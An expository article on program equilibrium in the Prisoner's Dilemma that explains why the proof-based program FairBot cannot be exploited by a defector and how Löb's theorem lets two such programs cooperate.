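# Why a proof-based cooperator cannot be exploited by a defector

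## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it has become the standard model of failed cooperation.

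In one variant of the game, the players are computer programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A player can submit a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can defect while this program cooperates. The program still cooperates with programs of the same kind, even in a single-round game.

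### The payoffs

Four letters stand for the payoffs. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward) to each of two cooperators, P (punishment) to each of two defectors, and S to a player who cooperates with a defector, the "sucker". The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T is above R, R above P, and P above S. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1 the table looks like this, the player's own payoff first in each cell:

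| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent cooperates, a player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better whatever the opponent does, so it is a strictly dominant action. The opponent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

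This argument holds even if the opponent is irrational, as J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics noted in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). But it compares the player's two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. This is reasonable when the players cannot see each other, because neither can respond to the other's choice.

### Players that submit programs

In this version of the game, each player writes a program instead of choosing an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each submits a program, and a computer runs both programs, which can read each other as files. Each program's output is its player's action, and the table above gives the payoffs. X(Y) denotes the action that program X outputs when it receives the source code of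 program Y, and (C,D) denotes the outcome in which the program under discussion cooperates and its opponent defects.

The game is still played only once, so the programs cannot punish each other in a later round and do not need to remember earlier games. The rules must ensure that every program gives an answer. Howard imposes a time limit, and Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops.

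The dominance argument changes when programs can read each other's code. D still beats C by one point against any fixed action of the opponent. But the opponent's program can output different actions for different source code, so a player who replaces a cooperating program with a defecting one may also change what the opponent does.

Two programs make no use of this. DefectBot defects against everyone and CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, both without looking at their input. When they meet, DefectBot gets 3 and CooperateBot gets −1. The simplest program that does use its input is CliqueBot:

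```
CliqueBot(X):
    if X is identical to CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

A program can compare its opponent's text with its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard shows how with an algorithm in plain English, made up of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage again, in quotation marks. The quoted passage doesn't have to contain another copy of itself, so there is no endless regress. Programmers call this trick quining, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computation, guarantees that it works for programs in general.

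CliqueBot is safe. If it cooperates with X, then X is CliqueBot, character for character. Both programs then perform the same computation on the same input, so X cooperates too, and (C,D) cannot arise. It also earns more than DefectBot in the right company. Howard imagines a tournament of five constant defectors and five copies of his self-recognising program, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs above, each defector meets nine opponents who defect and scores 0. Each self-recogniser gets 2 from each of its four copies and 0 from the defectors, which makes 8. (Howard's own P and S are one point higher, and his totals are 9 and 13.)

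A trivial difference in code can stop two CliqueBots from cooperating. Suppose one is a copy of the other with one word changed in a comment, a line that the computer skips when it runs the program. Both still cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against everyone else. But because their files differ, they defect against each other, and both get 0 instead of 2. Howard makes the same point with a few extra spaces.

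A program can be made to cooperate with slightly more opponents. Howard suggests comparing only the part of each program that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest may differ. The economist Mikio Nakayama generalises Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs. A programmer could also add a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object to such lists because somebody, rather than the program itself, has to work out beforehand which opponents belong on them.

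A program that checks only part of its opponent's code can be easier to exploit than one that checks all of it. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of open-source programs in which many entrants cooperated if the opponent's code contained a certain string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A defector can include that string and still defect. Howard had earlier compared this weakness to the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others who have the label. Mutants with the label but without the tendency to help can exploit those who help them. CliqueBot avoids this problem because its label is its whole program, which an opponent can't copy and still behave differently.

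So the test should concern what the opponent does, and the opponent's code should matter only as evidence of that. A program can find out what DefectBot or CooperateBot does by running it. But if the opponent also starts by running its opponent, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches an answer. A proof can show what a program will do without running it.

### Proofs, Peano Arithmetic and the box

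A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise language. Each statement is either an axiom, which is accepted without proof, or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. The last statement is the one proved. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A computer can also go through all possible lists in order of length and check each one.

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms define counting up by one, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction: if something holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. PA can also express statements about computer programs, because a program is a string of characters and any string can be encoded as a number. "Program X outputs C when given Y" then becomes a statement about numbers.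 If X does output C when given Y, PA can prove it, because one can write out the program's run step by step as a calculation.

A proof system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can still prove false statements, just as a witness can tell a false story that contains no contradictions.

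A precise example of such a system requires one more piece of notation. Proofs can also be encoded as numbers, so arithmetic can express the claim that a proof exists. For a statement φ, the formula □φ (read "box φ") is the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that "PA proves φ" is an assertion made from outside the system, whereas □φ is a sentence that can appear as a line in a PA proof. The difference matters whenever programs search for proofs, because a proof about such a program has to refer to proofs.

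The sentence ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not", says that PA has no proof of 0 = 1. It is the usual way of writing "PA is consistent" inside arithmetic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem tells us that PA cannot prove this sentence, unless PA is inconsistent. One can therefore add an axiom in either direction:

- PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, the new axiom is true and PA+1 is sound as well.
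- The opposite choice adds the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. The result contains no contradiction, since a contradiction would amount to a proof in PA of its own consistency. But the new axiom is false if PA is consistent.

The system with the false axiom is consistent but unsound, and it even proves a false statement about a program. A program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1, and outputs C as soon as it finds one, will search forever, but the system proves that it will output C.

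Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, since its axioms look like plain truths about counting. To predict programs, Levine needs only the weaker assumption that PA proves nothing false about those programs' outputs.

### FairBot and the meaning of "unexploitable"

With these tools the proof-based program takes only a few lines. Barasz and colleagues call it FairBot:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA has a proof that X(FairBot) = C:
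        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot refers to its own source code through quining, as CliqueBot does, but it doesn't require the opponent's code to have any particular text. In box notation, FairBot(X) = C exactly when □[X(FairBot) = C] is true. Against CooperateBot, for instance, the proof is short because CooperateBot returns C on every input. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and both players get 2. Changing a comment in CooperateBot's code would make no difference, since comments don't affect a program's output.

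This version has no limit on the length of the proofs it searches, so when no proof exists the search never finishes. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) deals with this by giving the program an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether a proof exists. FairBot(k) is a version that could in principle be run. It checks every proof of at most k symbols and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Some papers call it DUPOC or DupocBot, from "defect unless proof of cooperation".

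FairBot and CliqueBot are both *conditional cooperators*, meaning they cooperate only when they have evidence that the other player cooperates. Experimental economists use the term differently, for people who contribute to a common pot when others do.

Barasz and colleagues also define safety, calling a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. An unexploitable program never receives the −1 payoff in the table, whatever its opponent. CliqueBot is unexploitable, by the argument given earlier. CooperateBot is not, because it cooperates with DefectBot, which defects against it. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. Unexploitability is therefore easy to achieve on its own. It is harder to combine with cooperation across a wide range of opponents, which Howard had already raised as an open problem.

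### Where the idea came from

R. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard found the same solution independently and learned of McAfee's work only when his own paper was about to be printed. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee wrote his version as a formula of recursion theory, the mathematics of computation, while Howard wrote his in BASIC. Howard credits the setting to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

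Tennenholtz revived the idea in 2004 and called it *program equilibrium*, meaning a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. His cooperating program again compared the two source files.

The idea of searching for proofs instead of comparing files came from outside the journals. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, posted *AI cooperation in practice* in 2010. His program checks all proofs up to some enormous length and cooperates if it finds one showing that it and its opponent return the same value. Slepnev called his argument tentative and said he had been studying the subject for four days. In 2012 he posted draft sections of a paper, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, with a more careful version that tolerates differences in coding style and comments. Slepnev's programs look for a proof that the two actions match, whereas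 FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues credit an unpublished draft by Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Their own paper grew out of a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley in April 2013. It placed FairBot in a larger family of programs that act on what they can prove about each other.

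## Why FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it

FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. So if PA is sound, any opponent FairBot cooperates with also cooperates with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues give this argument, which relies on several features of FairBot and its proof system. Changing any one of them can make the program exploitable.

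### The argument step by step

Let X be any program that defects against FairBot, so that X(FairBot) = D.

1. X outputs only one action, so the sentence "X(FairBot) = C" is false.
2. PA is sound, so it has no proof of a false sentence. No proof of "X(FairBot) = C" exists, however long.
3. FairBot cooperates with X only if there is such a proof. There is none, so FairBot defects.

The outcome is (D,D), and both players get 0.

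The first opponent is DefectBot, which returns D on every input. FairBot searches for a proof of "DefectBot(FairBot) = C", but this sentence is false, so the search can't succeed. FairBot then defects, because its code returns D when it finds no proof of cooperation. It doesn't need to recognise DefectBot's code or prove that DefectBot defects.

The only fact about X that the three steps use is that it defects, so the argument holds even if X is extremely long, has deliberately confusing code, and runs its own proof searches. A defector gains nothing by including the string "I will cooperate with you", as in the tournament Filan recalled, because the string doesn't make a false sentence provable.

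X's author can even know FairBot's code when writing X. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study such an opponent, DupocTrollBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. DupocTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally FairBot(k), and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. When k is large enough for DupocTrollBot to recognise FairBot(k), both programs defect.

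The same reasoning covers programs that search for somewhat different proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If CIMCIC cooperates, it has found a proof of that sentence, and the sentence is true because the proof system is sound. Since CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent must cooperate too.

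Slepnev's program, which looks for a proof that both players return the same action, is safe for a similar reason. If the actions match and its own action is C, the opponent's action is also C. A comment on the LessWrong post *is there only one fairbot* gives another example, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Applying soundness once shows that PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and applying it again shows that the opponent cooperates.

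### The four possible outcomes

The table lists the outcomes of a match between FairBot and an arbitrary opponent, with FairBot's action and payoff first.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Can it occur? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 2, 2 | Yes | CooperateBot, whose cooperation has a short proof |
| (D,D) | 0, 0 | Yes | DefectBot |
| (D,C) | 3, −1 | Yes | An opponent that cooperates, although FairBot has no proof of it |
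| (C,D) | −1, 3 | No | It would require a proof of a false sentence |

A proof of cooperation guarantees that the opponent cooperates, but FairBot can fail to find one even when the opponent does cooperate, as in the (D,C) row. For example, FairBot(10), which checks only proofs of at most ten symbols, defects against CooperateBot. A proof has to contain the sentence it proves, and "CooperateBot(FairBot(10)) = C" is already longer than ten symbols. FairBot(10) gets 3 and CooperateBot gets −1.

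It is harder to find a cooperator that the unlimited FairBot defects against. If the opponent's run ends with output C, PA can prove this by writing out the run as a calculation, and FairBot cooperates. So the opponent's action has to depend on a search that never ends. One such opponent uses an oracle to check whether PA is consistent, then outputs C if it is and D otherwise. Since PA is consistent, this program cooperates. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program cooperates, and FairBot defects.

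Duclaux and colleagues worked out how FairBot(k) fares against twelve programs, including a copy of itself, when k is large. The outcome is (C,C) with four of them, (D,D) with three, and (D,C) with one. The other four outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs, but no solution to it would lead to (C,D).

### Why the guarantee holds for every k

A limit on proof length doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a proof of at most k symbols is still a proof. Critch and colleagues show that FairBot(k) never gets the outcome (C,D), for any k and any opponent. Lowering k can only reduce the set of proofs FairBot(k) finds. This can turn cooperation with a friendly opponent into defection, but it can't make FairBot(k) cooperate with a defector. If k is too small for FairBot(k) to find any proof, it always defects, like DefectBot.

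The search method doesn't affect safety either. The version that Critch and colleagues analyse checks strings of characters in alphabetical order to see whether each is a valid proof, which takes an enormous amount of time. A better search would find proofs sooner, and a worse one could miss a proof that the opponent cooperates, but neither could lead to (C,D) as long as the program checks each proof correctly before acting on it. If the checker has an error, FairBot(k) might accept an invalid proof that a defector cooperates.

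Duclaux and colleagues prove the same guarantee and also write their proof in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. That might make an ordinary proof less reliable, but it doesn't here because the kernel checks each step regardless of who wrote it. A reader still has to judge whether the definitions describe the intended game. Duclaux and colleagues list the ten definitions that the result depends on, apart from an existing library of formal logic.

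Some results about FairBot(k) hold at every k because soundness alone rules out a proof, as in the match with DefectBot. The others, such as the result for the match with CooperateBot, hold only above some value of k because FairBot(k) has to find a proof that fits within the limit.

The guarantee is weaker when programs use random numbers. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot(k) that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q itself. Such a proof doesn't determine what the opponent does on a particular occasion. If q is 0.9, the opponent cooperates with probability exactly 0.9, and the two programs draw their random numbers independently, then FairBot cooperates while its opponent defects (C,D) with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

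### What PA cannot prove about FairBot

The argument for FairBot's safety assumes that PA is sound. PA can't prove its own soundness, so it can't prove even the argument's simplest consequence, that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

By FairBot's definition, the sentence FairBot(DefectBot) = D is equivalent to

¬□[DefectBot(FairBot) = C],

which means that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Suppose PA could prove this. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA can itself carry out this piece of reasoning. It can therefore also prove the contrapositive: if there is some sentence that PA doesn't prove, then PA is consistent. A PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot would thus lead, in a few more lines, to a PA proof that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this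 out, unless PA is inconsistent.

PA+1 has the missing assumption as an axiom, and it can prove that FairBot defects:

1. PA proves that DefectBot(FairBot) = D, because DefectBot returns D on every input. PA+1 can verify that this proof exists.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot(FairBot) = C, PA would be inconsistent.
3. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent. So PA has no proof that DefectBot(FairBot) = C.
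4. FairBot cooperates only if there is such a proof, so it defects.

Barasz and colleagues call the difference between PA and PA+1 essential to their work. It matters when another program has to prove that FairBot will defect, which is why PrudentBot, also from their paper, uses PA+1 to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. The difference doesn't affect FairBot's own safety, because FairBot never needs a proof that it will defect.

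The limitation applies to every opponent, not only DefectBot. For any opponent X, FairBot(X) = D means that PA has no proof that X cooperates with FairBot, and any statement that PA has no proof of something implies that PA is consistent. So PA can't prove that FairBot defects against any program. Nor can it prove that FairBot is unexploitable. Since PA can prove that DefectBot defects, a PA proof that (C,D) never occurs would yield a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. One has to argue for FairBot's safety from outside PA, as the three steps above do.

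A comment on the LessWrong post *yet more modal combat* describes a match in which FairBot's refusal to cooperate without a proof leaves both players worse off. FairBot's opponent first looks for a PA proof that FairBot cooperates, and if it finds one, it defects to get the payoff of 3. Otherwise it searches in a stronger proof system and cooperates if that system proves that FairBot cooperates. To prove that this opponent cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that the opponent's first search fails. PA can't prove that, so FairBot defects. If the stronger system is sound, it can't prove that FairBot cooperates, so the opponent also defects and both get 0.

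When searches are limited to proofs of at most k symbols, PA can in principle prove that a search fails. There are only finitely many such proofs, so a proof can check each one and record that none works. But this record may be much longer than k symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues use an odd program to show that in some cases it has to be longer than k. The program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false sentence. So its search fails and it defects, which means that "this program defects" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

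Four matches are undecided because it is not known how much longer such proofs must be in general. One of the four opponents defects if it finds a proof that the program it faces is a particular program other than FairBot(k), and otherwise cooperates, so it always cooperates with FairBot(k). But to prove this, FairBot(k) has to prove, in at most k symbols, that the opponent's search, which has the same length limit, fails. If the proof fits, the outcome is (C,C), and otherwise it is (D,C).

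### A consistent system that proves something false

To see why soundness matters, let FairBot search in T, the consistent but unsound system from the first section: PA with the added axiom that PA is *in*consistent. The opponent X ignores its input and consults an oracle:

```
X(Y):
    if PA has a proof of 0 = 1:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

T's extra axiom states that PA proves 0 = 1. T can prove from X's code that X returns C if PA proves 0 = 1, so T proves that X(FairBot) = C. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. But PA is consistent, so X returns D. The outcome is (C,D), so FairBot gets −1 and X gets 3.

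Only the proof system in FairBot's code has changed, and every step in the proof it finds follows from T's axioms. A limit on proof length wouldn't help much, since the proof is short. Matches against other FairBots might not reveal the problem either. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using T still reaches mutual cooperation with a FairBot using PA+1, although the two systems' extra axioms contradict each other.

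X can exploit FairBot only because X's output depends on an infinite search. Suppose instead that X's run against FairBot ended after finitely many steps with output D. PA could then prove that X(FairBot) = D by a step-by-step calculation of the run, and so could T, which includes all of PA's axioms. Since T is consistent, it could not also prove that X(FairBot) = C, so FairBot would defect. The same argument works for any consistent system that includes PA, even if some of its axioms are false.

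For example, X could check only the first million proofs instead of consulting an oracle. It finds no proof of 0 = 1 among them and returns D. T can repeat this calculation, so it proves that X returns D. T still has the false axiom that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, but this only implies that the proof comes after the first million.

In a game where every program has to finish, FairBot is safe if its proof system is consistent. Howard's time limit and Tennenholtz's language without loops both ensure that programs finish. For such programs, Levine's weaker assumption, that PA proves nothing false about their outputs, follows from PA's consistency. FairBot's safety requires soundness only when an opponent's action can depend on an infinite search, as it can for programs with oracles.

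FairBot's proof system must at least be consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a FairBot using it would cooperate with everyone. FairBot(k) would cooperate with any given opponent once k was large enough to fit the proof of a contradiction and the few further lines needed to derive that the opponent cooperates.

### Cooperation as the default

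FairBot defects when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues also study the program with the opposite default, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot:

```
CupodBot(k)(X):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that X(CupodBot(k)) = D:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CupodBot(k) defects only when it has proved that its opponent defects. By soundness, the opponent then does defect, so the outcome (D,C), in which CupodBot defects against a cooperator, never occurs. This guarantee protects CupodBot's opponents but not CupodBot itself, which cooperates whenever its search fails, without any evidence about what the opponent will do.

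The search can fail because k is too small. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because the proof that DefectBot defects is easy but takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. FairBot(10) also fails to find a proof when it plays DefectBot, but it then defects and gets 0.

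A larger k protects CupodBot(k) from DefectBot but not from FairBot(k). When both programs have unlimited searches, CupodBot looks for a PA proof that FairBot defects against it. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against any program, so CupodBot cooperates. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Such a proof would show that CupodBot's search fails, which PA also can't prove. So FairBot defects, and the outcome is (D,C), with FairBot's action first. FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1.

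That argument doesn't carry over directly to limited searches, because PA can prove, with a long enough proof, that a limited search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot(k) still exploits CupodBot(k) when k is large, but left the problem open. They considered a symmetry argument. Exchanging C and D in FairBot's code gives CupodBot's code, so one might expect the two programs to take opposite actions when they meet. The outcome would then be (C,D) or (D,C), and FairBot's guarantee would rule out (C,D).

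An argument that swaps C and D in the two programs isn't quite valid, because the swap doesn't change the proof checker. Suppose the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1. Arithmetic treats 0 and 1 differently, so a proof that a program outputs 0 needn't turn into an equally long proof that the swapped program outputs 1. With a strict limit on proof length, a difference of one symbol could decide whether a search succeeds.

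Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They also include the axiom with the symbols exchanged.

If we exchange the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system, we get a valid proof of the exchanged sentence with the same number of symbols. PA's axioms don't contain the action symbols, so they stay the same. The new axiom becomes its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic apply equally to both symbols.

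The remaining technical difficulty is that sentences in arithmetic refer to programs by number, and an ordinary number contains no action symbols to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains these symbols. Exchanging them turns the expression for FairBot(k) into the one for CupodBot(k), and vice versa.

When FairBot(k) plays CupodBot(k), it looks for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", while CupodBot(k) looks for a proof of "FairBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". Swapping the two programs and swapping cooperation with defection turns each sentence into the other, so either both have proofs of at most k symbols or neither does.

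- If both searches succeeded, FairBot(k) would cooperate and CupodBot(k) would defect. But FairBot(k) would then have proved that CupodBot(k) cooperates, which would be false. Soundness rules this out.
- So both searches fail, and each program does what its code prescribes in that case. FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

FairBot(k) gets 3 and CupodBot(k) gets −1 for every search limit k, provided that both have the same limit. The authors have checked this result in Lean.

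The result applies to the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues constructed, whereas Critch and colleagues had left the choice of system open. In a system without the exact symmetry, the symmetry argument doesn't rule out one search succeeding while the other fails. The outcome would be (C,C) if only FairBot's search succeeded and (D,D) if only CupodBot's did. Soundness still rules out (C,D) in all of these systems.

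### A proof about a different match

A program can use a sound proof system, defect by default and still be exploitable, if the proof it looks for concerns the wrong match. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with a program called JustBot:

```
JustBot(X):
    if PA has a proof that X(FairBot) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

JustBot differs from FairBot only in whose code the proof is about. FairBot uses quining to refer to its own code and looks for a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. JustBot instead contains a fixed copy of FairBot's code and looks for a proof that X cooperates with that program.

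A program Y can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else. PA easily proves that Y(FairBot) = C, so JustBot cooperates with Y. But JustBot's code differs from FairBot's, so Y defects, and JustBot gets −1 while Y gets 3. The proof that JustBot found is correct, but it only shows how Y treats FairBot. When FairBot plays Y, both cooperate and each get 2.

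JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent, because each cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X(FairBot) = C. Yet only JustBot can be exploited. Opponents can read a program's code and respond to it, so whether the program is exploitable can depend on how its code is written as well as on what it does.

Opponents that respond only to actions can't exploit JustBot. Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs called *modal agents*, which base their decisions on what they can prove about an opponent's actions and ignore how the opponent's code is written. FairBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot belong to this class, but CliqueBot doesn't. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, FairBot does too, and FairBot's guarantee ensures that the agent cooperates with FairBot. A modal agent treats JustBot exactly as it treats FairBot, so it also cooperates with JustBot.

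Barasz and colleagues don't expect a program like JustBot to arise naturally. But a programmer could accidentally produce one by copying FairBot's code, changing it slightly, and leaving the original code in the sentence to be proved. The modified program would then look for a proof that its opponent cooperates with the original FairBot, so an opponent that recognised the original's exact text could exploit the modified program by cooperating only with the original.

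## How two FairBots still manage to cooperate

DefectBot can't be exploited either, and it doesn't need to search for proofs, so FairBot is only useful if it also cooperates. Cooperating with CooperateBot is easy because CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent. When FairBot meets another FairBot, each program's action depends on what PA can prove about the other's.

### Two outcomes that both fit the code

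Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the code of the two FairBots. If both cooperate, each has found a correct proof that the other cooperates. If both defect, neither has found such a proof, which makes sense because the other does not cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, although most people guess that they defect. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither can cooperate first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. At first, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them. FairBot's code doesn't mention payoffs, so it can't cooperate for that reason.

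But a proof can exist without either program making a first move. The question is whether PA has one, and Löb's theorem answers it.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem says that for any sentence φ, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who takes PA to be sound believes this for every φ. By Löb's theorem, though, PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove merely that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, PA could prove the hypothesis. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

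The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about the box:

- **Fact 1.** If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A, by checking the proof of A step by step.
- **Fact 2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- **Fact 3.** PA proves □A → □□A. This is Fact 1 carried out inside PA.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Quining works for sentences as well as programs, so there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves

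ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ),

where ↔ means "if and only if". So ψ is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of these lines:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the equivalence and Facts 1 and 2.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1 and Fact 2.
3. □ψ → □φ, because Fact 3 gives □□ψ whenever □ψ holds.
4. □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
5. ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 4.
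6. □ψ, from line 5 and Fact 1.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Let φ be "FairBot(FairBot) = C". If PA proves φ, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA can derive this implication, □φ → φ, from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. FairBot finds that proof, so both copies cooperate and each gets 2.

As we saw earlier, PA can't prove that FairBot defects against any program, so there is no matching proof of defection. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the "positive criterion for action" in FairBot's code, which makes it cooperate when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

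CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so the argument that leads two FairBots to cooperate leads two CupodBots to defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that this happens between two copies of CupodBot(k) when k is large.

Critch and colleagues got a similar case wrong in 2022. Their program DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. But that sentence is true whenever DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the sentence and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so DIMCID defects against everyone once its limit on proof length is large enough, as Duclaux and colleagues point out.

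### Two FairBots with different code

The argument above relies on the two programs being identical, so that one sentence describes both actions. Barasz and colleagues also give a derivation for two programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, whose authors may have written them differently. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The symbol ∧ means "and". PA proves each line:

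1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves that FairBot₁ does, and vice versa. This follows from their code.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate also gives a proof that each one does.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Only line 1 depends on the programs, and it concerns what they do with a proof, so their comments, coding style and even programming language can differ. Two FairBots with different comments each get 2, whereas two such CliqueBots each get 0.

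The two FairBots can also use different proof systems, as in the earlier example where each adds an axiom to PA and the two axioms contradict each other. They still cooperate because every PA proof is also a proof in both larger systems. A PA proof of A ∧ B would therefore make both programs cooperate, so line 4 still holds, with the box referring to PA. Löb's theorem then gives a PA proof of A ∧ B.

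### Payor's rule

The 2026 post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* objects that even someone who understands this proof may find it hard to imagine being a FairBot and deciding to cooperate. The post gives a more intuitive argument using a rule that James Payor suggested.

The post defines betrayal as defecting even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. Under Payor's rule, a player cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent won't betray it, that is, when PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

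Let A and B now say that players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other. If both follow Payor's rule, then A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A), and PA can prove the following:

1. A → (□B → A). If player 1 cooperates, it doesn't betray player 2, because betrayal requires defecting.
2. □A → □(□B → A). If PA proves that player 1 cooperates, it also proves that player 1 doesn't betray player 2.
3. □A → B. In that case player 2's rule tells it to cooperate, so player 2 never betrays player 1.
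4. □(□A → B). PA has just proved line 3.
5. A. Player 1's rule tells it to cooperate.

Exchanging the players gives B. The argument doesn't need a self-referential sentence like ψ, or Fact 3.

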